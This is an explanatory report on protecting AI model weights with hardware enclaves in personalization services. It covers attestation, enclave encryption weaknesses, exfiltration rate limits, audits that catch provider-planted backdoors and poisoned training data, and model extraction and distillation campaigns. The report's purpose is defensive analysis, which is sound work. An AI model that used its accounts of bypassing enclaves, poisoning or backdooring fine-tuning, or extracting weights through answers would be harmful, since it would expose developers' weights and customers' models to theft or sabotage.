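# Can hardware enclaves protect base weights behind personalization services?

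## Base weights, personalization and hardware enclaves

The base weights of an AI model are the numbers produced by its training. Anyone who has both the weights and the architecture, which fixes the order of the calculations, can run the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. At two bytes each, that is several hundred gigabytes to several terabytes. A personalization service starts from one set of base weights, also called the parent checkpoint, and adapts the model to one customer's data or preferences. Providers that keep their weights closed want the customer to get the adapted behaviour without getting the base weights.

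Stolen base weights are commercially valuable because a copy is nearly as useful as the original. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in GPU memory, reports that training a leading model takes months of engineering, carefully chosen data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. A competitor who obtains the weights can fine-tune or sell the model at almost no further cost. Theft also creates a safety risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), thieves would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that restrain the developer, and they might run the model without its safeguards. The report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

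A California law requires developers of frontier models to describe how they secure unreleased weights against transfer or modification by "internal or external parties", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for meeting the AI Act, is more specific. Its signatories commit to encrypting unreleased weights in storage and in transit, and to protecting them during use with attested hardware enclaves "as appropriate".

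### Ways to personalize a model

Full fine-tuning continues training on the customer's data and may change every base weight. Each customer therefore gets a complete new model, which is expensive to store and run. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the most common alternative, gives the example of GPT-3, where each customer's version would have its own 175 billion weights.

An adapter avoids this by leaving the base weights fixed and training a small set of extra weights beside them. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the adapter corrects a weight matrix W0 by adding the product of two thin matrices:

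W = W0 + BA

If W0 has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds 67,108,864 numbers. Suppose the provider chooses a rank of 16. Then B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns, and each holds 131,072 numbers. The adapter for this matrix therefore has 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W0. A reduces the 8,192 incoming values to 16, B expands those 16 back to 8,192, and the model adds the result to W0's own output. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count as the rank multiplied by the sum of the number of inputs and the number of outputs. The adapter is small, but BA can express only corrections of rank 16 or less.

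For GPT-3, the *LoRA* paper reports 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters than full fine-tuning and a third of the GPU memory, with results on par or better on the models tested. After training, the service can either merge the adapter into the base weights or keep it as a separate module and load it when the customer calls, as *DAgent* (2025), a paper on a data-analysis system, mentions in passing. A separate adapter is a small file that contains none of the base weights, but a merged matrix is the base plus a small correction, so the provider has to keep it as secret as the base itself.

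Instructions and stored context do not change the model's weights. The service stores a customer's preferences, documents or earlier conversations and gives the relevant parts to the model with each question. In the terms of *Confidential Inference Systems*, this material is model input, like the question itself.

All of these methods nevertheless have to read the base weights. Full fine-tuning reads and rewrites them. Training an adapter reads them at every step, because the adapter learns from the whole model's errors. Every personalized answer also comes from multiplying inputs by weights, and the processor needs the actual values for that. Computing on encrypted values is possible, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature in 2025 for the scale of AI inference. Ordinary encryption protects the weights on disk and on the network, but a machine has to decrypt them in memory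 to use them, so with ordinary encryption alone, their security depends on who controls that machine.

### Three parties and two aims

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties to any use of a model. The model owner built or trained the model and wants to keep its weights and architecture secret. The data owner supplies the inputs and wants to keep them and the answers secret. The service provider runs the hardware and wants to assure the other two that it can't see their secrets. The paper assumes that none of the three trusts the others.

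Personalization complicates this scheme a little. When a customer adapts a base model with its own data, the paper allows that the "model owner" may be the organization that did the adapting. A personalized model can therefore have two owners, one with a claim to the base and one with a claim to the adapter, and an arrangement that satisfies the customer may give no protection to the company that trained the base. The paper also does not cover fine-tuning. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from RAND, the security firm Irregular and others, argues that fine-tuning needs protection equivalent to that of inference, but notes that current efforts deal mainly with inference. It lists confidential fine-tuning among the projects that still need doing.

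The customer wants to hide its data from the model owner and the host, while the model owner wants to hide its weights from the customer and the host. Marketing for "confidential AI" easily blurs these two aims. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat them as independent, so a system may serve either or both, and each aim needs its own design because data and weights take different paths through the machine.

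Vendors' designs aim to protect user data, model weights or both. Cohere's *Security Model* for its Model Vault Encrypted service states that the purpose is to protect prompts and responses, even from the infrastructure operator. NVIDIA proposes a design in which a model provider places its model on a customer's premises and "retains exclusive control of model weights and source code". The design also promises the customer control over its data. Anthropic's announcement, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, opens with users' sensitive information and names the security of model weights as one of two main reasons for adopting the technique.

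An enclave design protects data if the customer checks the machine before sending it data, and protects weights if the model owner checks the machine before sending it the key to the weights. A bank that runs an open model in an enclave on a rented server can protect its data this way, but it has no secret weights to protect. The question here is whether enclaves can protect weights.

### Four arrangements and who could reach the weights

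The cases in the rest of the report fall into four arrangements. For each one, the table lists who could reach the base weights if the provider relied only on ordinary security. "Host operator" means whoever controls the physical machine, its firmware and its hypervisor (the software that runs and separates the virtual machines on one server).

| Arrangement | Insider at the provider | Host operator | Customer | Someone with physical access |
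|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's own servers | Yes, through storage, keys or running machines | The provider itself | Only indirectly, through the model's answers | Data-centre staff or an intruder |
| A rented cloud | Yes, through the provider's cloud account and keys | The cloud company and its administrators | Only indirectly, through the model's answers | The cloud company's staff or an intruder |
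| The customer's own machine | Yes, in the copies the provider keeps | The customer, or a contractor it employs | Yes, as owner of the machine | The customer, for as long as it likes |
| An adapter or part of the model handed over | Yes, in the base that stays behind | Whoever runs the part that stays behind | Holds the handed-over part; may try to infer the rest | The customer, for the part it holds |

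On the provider's own servers, the customer has no direct access to the weights, and the main threats are the provider's staff and outsiders who have taken over staff accounts. The measures against these threats are largely organizational. For example, the European code calls for a register of every stored copy, background checks, and a limit on the number of people with direct access. An enclave can also help by limiting what an administrator can see. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that even the owner might have no direct access to the weights, from the start of training onwards.

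Running a model on a rented cloud gives a second organization potential access to its weights. According to *CloakLM*, companies tend to train models on purpose-built clusters under tight control, while inference is spread over rented accelerators, shared data centres and many locations, and uses the same checkpoint for millions of requests. The cloud company's administrators control the hypervisor and, in an ordinary deployment, can read the memory of any virtual machine. The company would risk losing business if they did, which may or may not be enough to reassure a model owner.

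When the model runs on the customer's own machine, the customer and the host operator are the same party, or at least on the same side. Demand for this setup comes from organizations that are not allowed to send their data elsewhere. Gekker and colleagues see enclaves as the way for providers to run closed models on hardware they do not own while keeping control of the weights. Under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the customer decides what data goes in and what the system may log, but must never hold unencrypted weights or the keys to them. The platform operator is responsible for keeping the system available and can always switch it off. The document lists threats the design does not cover, including physical attack and side channels, which are leaks through timing, memory traffic and similar effects. The customer owns the building and so could attempt a physical attack, which limits the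 "exclusive control" promised in NVIDIA's companion design.

A provider can instead give the customer an adapter or part of the model. The protection then depends on how much the customer can learn from those weights about the ones the provider withholds. An enclave may protect the withheld weights, but it cannot undo the disclosure of the rest.

In all four arrangements, the customer can still ask the model questions, even with an enclave. Model extraction uses the answers, which the service is meant to deliver, to rebuild the weights or make a working copy of the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore treat defences against extraction as a separate part of keeping a model confidential.

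### How an enclave works

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is a region of a processor and its memory that even the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. Among the main products for servers with Intel and AMD processors, Intel's SGX, from 2015, protects a single program, whereas AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, known as a confidential virtual machine. Wilke (2025), in *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures*, a doctoral thesis from Lübeck that explains these products and presents attacks on them, says the industry shifted towards SEV-SNP and TDX because customers can move existing software into them with few changes.

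The processor isolates the enclave by enforcing access rules that no software on the host can override, including the operating system and hypervisor. SGX and TDX stop outside software from reading or writing the enclave's memory. SEV-SNP stops it only from writing, so a hostile host can still read the encrypted contents. When the processor switches from the enclave to other work, trusted hardware or firmware saves the enclave's working values in its private memory to hide them from the host. The hardware also disables debugging tools that would let an operator watch the program run.

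Data is unencrypted inside the chip. An engine in the memory controller encrypts it on its way to the memory modules, using keys that never reach the host's software. This mainly protects against someone with physical access to the hardware. Memory modules keep their contents for a while after the power goes off, especially when cold, so without encryption a thief could move a module to another computer and read it.

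**Attestation** gives the model owner evidence that the enclave exists, beyond the host's word. The host loads the starting software into the enclave, and the chip's root of trust, a component the chip maker controls, computes a fingerprint of that software. Once running, the enclave requests a report containing the fingerprint, the relevant security settings and version numbers, and usually a fresh public key. The root of trust signs the report with a private key, and the model owner checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates. If the host had altered the software, the fingerprint would be different.

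**Key release.** The host can read the enclave's starting software, so that software contains no secrets. The weights arrive separately, in encrypted form. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* says that a key service sends the decryption key into the enclave's protected memory only after a verification service has checked the enclave's attestation report against an approved list. The weights are then unencrypted inside the enclave and, if all goes well, nowhere else on that machine. Large models run mostly on GPUs, so the protected area has to include the GPU as well, which requires its own hardware and adds its own costs.

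The arrangement moves the model owner's trust from the host to the chip maker, whose signature is the basis of every attestation report, and to whoever runs the key service. The owner must also trust the program inside the enclave, since attestation establishes which program is running but not whether it is trustworthy. For that reason, Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all parties to be able to read the program's source code, and recommend a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the code and confirms that it gets the same binary. The field's stated goal is modest. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that the paper quotes, aims to reduce an operator's access until it is "not an economically or logically viable attack".

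### What large-memory enclaves gave up

Intel originally released SGX on client machines and later brought it to servers, according to *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025). Early versions limited enclaves to 256 megabytes, according to a passage quoted in a reader comment on *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025). Two matrices of the size used in the example above, at two bytes per number, would fill that.

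The limit came from the strength of the encryption. *SecScale* (2024) explains that the early design kept a counter for every block of memory and mixed it into the encryption, so that each write in effect used a new key. A tree of checksums protected the counters, and its root stayed on the chip, where nobody outside could touch it. More memory meant more counters and a deeper tree, which took longer to check. To reach useful sizes, Intel replaced this design with AES-XTS, a simpler cipher mode that needs no tree. Intel now advertises SGX enclaves of up to one terabyte. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX also use lightweight encryption suited to large memories.

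The change made the encryption deterministic, so the same data at the same address under the same key always encrypts to the same ciphertext. Someone who can watch the encrypted memory over time can see whether a write changed anything and whether an earlier value has returned, and Wilke shows that such patterns can be enough to reveal secret keys. The change also removed freshness, the guarantee that memory returns the latest value written. If someone puts an old ciphertext back in its place, the processor cannot detect it from the encryption alone.

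TDX is a partial exception. It can attach a 28-bit check value to each line of memory, which catches many kinds of tampering. Intel (2026) lists the option as the strongest of its three encryption schemes in this respect. However, the check value is stored in the same memory modules as the data it protects, so it does not restore freshness. Otherwise, the designs rely on the access rules described under isolation to keep attackers away from the ciphertext. Those rules restrict software on the host but cannot stop a person from connecting a device to the wires between processor and memory.

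Intel and its critics disagree about whether enclaves should be expected to stop attackers with physical access. After researchers used such access to attack SGX, Intel (2025) answered that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality, and no integrity or anti-replay protection, against attackers with physical capabilities, and that such attacks were outside its scope. Intel took the same position on newer processors in its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement. The security writer Bruce Schneier replied that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Wilke's thesis supports him on the original purpose of enclaves, since it lists attackers with physical access among those that enclaves aim to stop. Intel has a stronger case about what the present chips deliver, and says it published the limitation in 2021.

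Whether an enclave can protect base weights depends on who controls physical access to the server. Intel advises anyone who relies on an enclave to find out how the platform's owner protects it physically, and notes that owners can identify their own machines during attestation. A provider can secure servers in its own data centre and can require a cloud company by contract to secure the ones it rents. On the customer's premises, the customer controls access to the server and is also the party the weights are meant to be protected from. RAND's recommendations for protecting the most dangerous models, as reported by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, call for enclaves with defences against physical attack. An enclave whose maker excludes such attacks from its threat model cannot meet that condition without locks and guards around it.

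## Fine-tuning on the provider's own servers

The most common way to personalize a closed model is to have its provider fine-tune it. The customer uploads examples of the behaviour it wants, the provider trains the model on them, and the customer can then use the result only through an API. Both the base weights and the tuned weights stay with the provider. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how customers could audit such services, cites OpenAI's count of hundreds of thousands of models made this way.

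OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and no longer accepts new users, according to its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* page. It told developers about the change on 7 May 2026. *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's developer forum, quotes an email saying active customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027. Models they have already tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires the base model. Customers can't move these models elsewhere because they never had the weights, so their spending on data and testing pays off only while the base model stays in service. The user who started the thread complained that the closure hurts the main appeal of using OpenAI.

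Amazon, by contrast, extended hosted fine-tuning to twelve more models in March 2026, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026). All twelve are open-weight, so anyone can download them and there are no secret base weights to protect. For closed models, Jin and colleagues cite Google's 2025 documentation for tuning Gemini and a 2024 guide for tuning Claude 3 Haiku, an early Anthropic model, on Amazon's Bedrock service. They say that because the weights of Gemini and GPT are confidential, customers have to tune and use these models in the provider's cloud.

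### What an enclave adds when the weights never leave

In this arrangement an enclave would guard the weights against the provider's insiders and, on rented servers, against the cloud company.

Gekker and colleagues argue for both uses. Without hardware isolation, they write, security teams struggle to prevent accidental disclosure by insiders. A managed service on a rented cloud also brings the model owner's secrets, including its know-how about running large models at scale, into another company's systems. An enclave lets the two companies work together without giving each other extensive access. They also report that Microsoft and OpenAI are bringing confidential computing to inference on Azure, and that Amazon and Anthropic are doing so on AWS.

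Enclaves should protect the weights better from the cloud company than from the provider's own staff. The cloud company's administrators do not choose the software that receives the weights, whereas the provider's staff write it, maintain the list of approved versions and run the service that releases the key. Someone who controlled all three could approve a program that copies the weights out, and that program would still pass attestation. The provider has to divide these powers among several people to get much protection from insiders.

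Fine-tuning is also harder to fit into an enclave than answering questions. Training keeps the gradients (the corrections computed at each step) and the optimizer's running averages in memory alongside the weights. Jin and colleagues report that with AdamW, a common optimizer, those averages take twice as much memory as the weights. Full fine-tuning of a model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes per number, would therefore need about 16 GB for the weights, 16 GB for the gradients and 32 GB for the averages, before counting intermediate results. The enclave on their test server had 16 GB in total. Other servers allow larger enclaves, but training at a useful speed requires GPUs that can join the enclave, which reduces performance somewhat.

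The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security priorities. It is not on their list of the ten most cost-effective priorities, which also considers the effort required and how much others are already doing. Government-supported background checks for staff with sensitive access, which also protect against insiders, came tenth on that list. Only fourteen people took part in the scoring workshop, so small differences in rank mean little, but the experts evidently saw enclaves as valuable and hard to deploy.

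The secure weight module, ranked eighth in importance, does not exist yet. It would store the weights and do all the computing on them inside one tamper-resistant unit, without an operating system, hypervisor or drivers. Gekker and colleagues propose it because even the best current enclaves depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. They expect the full device to take several years. The chip they sketch keeps the weights in write-once memory and performs only inference, so a provider would still have to fine-tune on other machines.

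### Isolated networks and a limit on outbound traffic

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND Corporation report, recommends enclaves along with other measures, such as keeping copies of the weights on a few closely controlled systems and reducing the number of people who can access them. It also defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should withstand.

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out specific requirements for the highest of these levels. Their document is a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force that includes government specialists, data-centre operators and security engineers from AI companies. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

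The draft's main protection for weights is the "Weight Enclave", which is an isolated network rather than a region of a processor. It contains every machine that needs direct access to the protected weights, including those for training, fine-tuning and inference. Each Weight Enclave occupies a single facility, runs only tested and signed software, and belongs to a larger network with no connection to outside networks. Two people must approve critical operations on the protected models. Thiergart and colleagues also want the AI chips inside to deny the host access to their memory, so a hardware enclave would be one layer of protection within a Weight Enclave.

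Hardware at the network's edge limits how fast data can leave. An attacker who has defeated every other defence, and whom nobody has noticed, still has to send the weights through that connection. The draft leaves the limit to each organization, which should set it according to the size of the model and the attackers it expects. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and the limit is one megabit per second:

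time = 8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the weights being much larger than the answers that have to leave. A limit of one megabit per second allows 10.8 GB a day, enough for 2.7 million answers of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at about four bytes per token. A more popular service needs a higher limit, which gives the defenders less time. With a hundred times as many answers, it would need 100 megabits per second, and a terabyte could leave in about 22 hours. The draft suggests several ways to save capacity, such as removing the model's written reasoning from its responses before they cross the boundary.

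A fine-tuning service for outside customers could not run on the network as drafted, because the draft prohibits external connections. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind an AI company that is close to automating its own research and whose best models are worth more to it internally than as a product. The draft's rule about signed software would also cause difficulty. OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning, for instance, relies on a grading program that the customer defines, so the provider would have to test and sign each customer's grader or run it outside the Weight Enclave. A commercial service could still adopt the traffic limit by itself, since the limit does not depend on the rest of the network being cut off.

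### Auditing training on a model the customer cannot see

If the provider keeps the weights secret, the customer cannot check what it has bought. Jin and colleagues give the example of a customer who pays for three passes over 100,000 training examples and gets one pass over 50,000. The resulting model might answer a few test questions well and still be worse on unusual ones. A dishonest provider could also start from a cheaper base model, and a malicious employee could add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. A customer who could inspect the weights would have some chance of noticing these problems.

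Existing proof methods are too slow for large models. A zero-knowledge proof would let the provider prove it did a calculation correctly without revealing the weights, but Jin and colleagues cite up to 15 minutes of overhead per token for a model with 13 billion weights. They also tried training inside a CPU enclave. Training ViT-Large, a small image model, took 211 seconds instead of 7, and their larger models did not fit in the enclave.

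The AFTUNE system trains at nearly full speed on ordinary GPUs, then uses the enclave to check samples of the work. Before any contract, the provider publishes a hash of the base model. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes and does not reveal the data. The customer computes hashes of its training examples. These hashes fix the starting point of the training.

The provider divides training into blocks, each covering some of the model's layers for some of the training steps, such as four neighbouring layers for eight steps. It saves only what crosses the edges of each block: the values passed forward between layers, the gradients passed back, and the weights and optimizer state at the start and end. The provider keeps this saved data and sends the customer hashes of it.

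The customer then chooses some blocks to check. For each one, an enclave on the provider's side loads the saved data, compares it with the hashes, repeats the calculation and compares the results with the recorded ones. The customer receives the result of the check but none of the weights. The provider committed to the hashes before it knew which blocks the customer would choose, so it could not cheat only on the others. It also could not invent consistent data for a single block, because each block's inputs are its neighbours' outputs, in a chain that leads back to the published base model and the customer's own examples.

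The chance of catching a dishonest provider depends on the share of blocks the customer checks, π, and on the number of blocks the provider has corrupted, k:

chance of detection ≈ 1 − (1 − π)^k

Suppose the provider replaces 10% of 2,048 training examples, or about 205, with poisoned ones. A block covers eight steps of 16 examples each, or 128 examples, so the poisoned examples fit into two blocks. A customer who checks a random 20% of all blocks misses both with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and so detects the poisoning 36% of the time. But training examples enter only at the first layers, so a customer mainly worried about poisoning can use all its checks there and detect it much more often.

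Jin and colleagues calculated these probabilities for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, with blocks of four layers and eight steps:

| What the provider does | Share of blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half of the training steps | 5%, at random | 99.3% |
| Skips a quarter of the steps | 5%, at random | 87.3% |
| Poisons 10% of the examples | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
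| Poisons 10% of the examples | 10%, all where examples enter | 97.8% |
| Replaces every layer at one step | 20%, at random | 87.3% |
| Alters 20% of the weights at one step | 30%, at random | 51.4% |
| Alters 10% of the weights at one step | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

AFTUNE is therefore good at catching a provider that skips work to save money, because skipped work affects many blocks. It is much weaker against deliberate sabotage. In the last row, the altered weights fit into a single block, so the customer finds them only if it checks that block. With smaller blocks, the same change touches more of them and is easier to detect. Blocks of two layers raise detection in the last row to 74.9%, but they slow training further.

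The table assumes that the enclave recognizes a corrupted block when it checks one. This may be difficult because GPUs and CPUs round numbers differently, so even honest work does not match exactly. Jin and colleagues tested two known backdoor methods on Llama-3.1-8B and found deviations far larger than rounding errors. Checking individual answers after training was harder because rounding errors in bfloat16, the two-byte number format they used for training, were about as large as some changes that would alter an answer. They therefore recommend at least the four-byte float32 format for audited answers, which would double the memory needed for the weights of a model that otherwise runs in bfloat16.

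Recording the evidence made full fine-tuning with a simple optimizer 11% to 28% slower for Qwen3-14B and 18% to 36% slower for Llama-3.1-8B, depending on block size. With AdamW, the slowdown for Llama at the middle block size rose from 21% to 33%. With LoRA adapters, the slowdown was 13% to 17%.

Checking a block of Llama-3.1-8B at that size took 48 seconds in the enclave. The training run took 76 seconds and had at least 128 blocks, so checking all of them one after another would take more than an hour and a half. Checking a 5% sample takes under six minutes, and several enclaves can share the work.

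The evidence also takes up a lot of space. AFTUNE stored 206 GB for Qwen3-14B with 2,048 examples at the middle block size. Storage grows in proportion to the number of training steps, so a job with 100,000 examples would produce about 10 terabytes. With full fine-tuning, part of this is copies of the weights at different stages, and the provider has to guard every copy as carefully as the original.

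AFTUNE helps keep base weights secret only indirectly, by removing one good reason for a customer to demand them. It does not protect the weights from the provider's staff or from a cloud company, because the training runs on ordinary GPUs outside any enclave.

The customer also has to trust an enclave on hardware controlled by the provider being audited. Jin and colleagues assume that the enclave is secure and do not consider attacks on it. Enclave makers exclude physical attacks, but the provider has physical access to the machine. A provider willing to tamper with its own processor could in principle forge the audit. That effort seems excessive for saving a few hours of GPU time, but less so for planting a backdoor in an important customer's model.

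The published hash shows that training began from a particular base model, but not that the base model was sound. If the provider had planted a backdoor before publishing the hash, every block would still pass.

### What the answers give away

Neither an enclave nor a traffic limit blocks the model's answers, which the customer pays to receive. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that answers can reveal some of a model's weights. For less than $20, they recovered the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, up to a mathematical symmetry. This layer converts the model's internal state into a score for every possible next token. They also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo's internal state and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.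 The attack did not recover the models' other layers, which hold most of the weights.

Copying a model's behaviour does not require any of its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but competitors can do it without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported in February that three Chinese companies had made over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company's September report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gave much larger numbers:

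| Company, as identified by Anthropic | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
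| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

At its peak, the Alibaba campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day. With answers of 1,000 tokens, that traffic would slightly exceed the capacity of the one-megabit connection in the example above. A connection with enough bandwidth for a large commercial service would carry such a campaign easily.

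These attributions come from a company with a commercial interest in the matter, which also cites distillation to argue for chip export controls. A US government advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), supports the general picture. It names six companies and lists versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the models they copied. Some of its details are doubtful. It states that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both models came out after that.

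OpenAI found a similar campaign that began in early July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators wanted the model's protected reasoning, the internal record of how it works through a task. They got the material through ordinary use of the service, without breaking any encryption or compromising a database, so an enclave around the model would have made no difference.

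Reasoning is valuable because a student model learns more from worked solutions than from results. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's defences, gives the company's own measurements on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. A model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning therefore makes the copy worse, but the copy is still capable. The two scores do not show how much training on Claude's output improved the student, because that would require its score before the training.

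A behavioural copy differs from the stolen weights in ways that matter to the owner. The copier needs its own model to start from and the computing power to train it. The copy has different weights, so an adapter made for the original would not simply work on it. It also reflects the original at one point in time. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Someone with the stolen weights has the complete model at once, including abilities that no one thought to ask about, and can run it without the owner seeing any requests.

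The difference is smaller for safety. According to Gekker and colleagues, a thief can strip the safeguards from stolen weights with fairly little fine-tuning. Anthropic points out that a distilled copy does not inherit those safeguards. The company's experiments suggest that a student model can also gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities from exchanges that contain little about those subjects, because it picks up general reasoning skill.

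Developers have had some success limiting distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October that new methods had cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle, specifies that the figure counts tokens of extracted reasoning, so it excludes ordinary answers. It also excludes any extraction that Anthropic does not detect. According to 许, the defences restrict access to the reasoning, block attempts to extract it, and tighten usage limits on accounts that keep trying.

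NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend more monitoring and more information sharing between companies. They also advise developers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, so that the copier gains less. This would conflict with letting customers audit those answers. AFTUNE is meant partly to catch providers that manipulate responses, and a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would have good reason to complain about a failed check.

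Gekker and colleagues expect the problem to persist even with better hardware, because a secure weight module still has to produce answers. They call the copying of models through those answers an open problem for many uses. They suggest research into interfaces that reveal less, for example by withholding the reasoning, returning fewer details about the model's probabilities or adding carefully measured noise. Such limits would also reduce what honest customers get. Blocking distillers also reduces revenue. According to 许, Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of distillers' traffic. The company acknowledged that distillers are paying customers, which gives a provider a financial reason to do nothing about them.

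## Running Gemini on servers Google does not own

Organizations that are not allowed to send their data to an AI provider cannot use hosted fine-tuning. Defence agencies, banks and hospitals are often in this position, and for a long time they had to make do with open-weight models. Google now lets such customers run Gemini, its family of closed models, in their own buildings, which makes the customer the host operator of the machine that holds the base weights.

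Google sells Gemini for use on customers' premises through Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud software that runs there. *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) announced in April 2025 that Gemini would run on it. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two versions of the software. The air-gapped version is not connected to any outside network and runs on hardware that Google supplies. The connected version runs on the customer's own hardware, and Google manages the software over the internet. *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) reported the general release of Gemini on the air-gapped version that August. The public preview on the connected version followed on 3 September, according to *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes*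 (Google Cloud, 2025).

Two other offers give third parties more control. Cirrascale, a San Diego company that rents out AI servers, announced a Gemini appliance in April 2026. In November, Google said it would bring Gemini to Google Cloud Dedicated, a service run mainly by local partners and aimed largely at Europe, according to *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026).

| Offer | Hardware | Connection to Google | Gemini's status |
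|---|---|---|---|
| Google Distributed Cloud, connected | The customer's own | Constant | Public preview from September 2025 |
| Google Distributed Cloud, air-gapped | Supplied by Google | None | Generally available from August 2025 |
| Cirrascale's appliance | Cirrascale's or the customer's | Optional, according to Cirrascale | Preview from April 2026 |
| Google Cloud Dedicated | Run mainly by a local partner | Can do without it for 12 months | Planned, with no launch date |

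Most of the models on offer are from Google's faster, cheaper Flash line. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* that Gemini 3.5 Flash became generally available on the air-gapped version in October 2026. Stealing a model from one of these machines would therefore probably harm Google less than stealing its strongest model.

### The connected version

Google has documented the connected version in the most detail. The customer buys a Dell server in an exact configuration that Google has certified, and Google's software will not run on anything else. Google Cloud's *How it works* specifies two Intel processors, 2 terabytes of main memory and eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. Each GPU has 141 GB of memory, so a model that runs entirely on the GPUs must share 1,128 GB with the stored context of every conversation in progress. The only model listed is Gemini 2.5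 Flash.

Before a Google technician visits the site to install the software, the customer sends Google the server's service tag and an access key for the Intel service that supplies attestation certificates, according to Google Cloud's *Installation requirements*. The model runs inside confidential virtual machines based on Intel's TDX. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* states that the purpose is to protect "model weights and prompt data in use".

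The server's attestation service must exchange a regular signal, or heartbeat, with Google over the internet. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the confidential virtual machines shut down and stay down until it resumes. If a customer stops paying, or Intel announces a serious flaw in its processors, Google can stop vouching for the server, and the model will shut down soon afterwards. Customers' data stays on the premises, but they lose access to the model if their internet connection is down for more than 30 minutes.

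The heartbeat does not protect against someone who copies the weights while the machine still passes attestation. Limiting outbound traffic could slow such a thief in the provider's own data centre, but it does not help here because the customer runs the network and can physically remove a disk. Protection against this kind of theft therefore depends on whether the enclave keeps the weights unreadable while the model is running.

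Google and the customer split the host operator's powers. Google supplies and manages the software, while the customer procures and maintains the hardware, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. The customer also has the login to the server's management controller, a small separate computer for supervising the machine remotely, and needs that login during installation. Google's control of the software denies the customer some of the opportunities an ordinary host operator would have, but the customer can still open the case of a server in its own rack.

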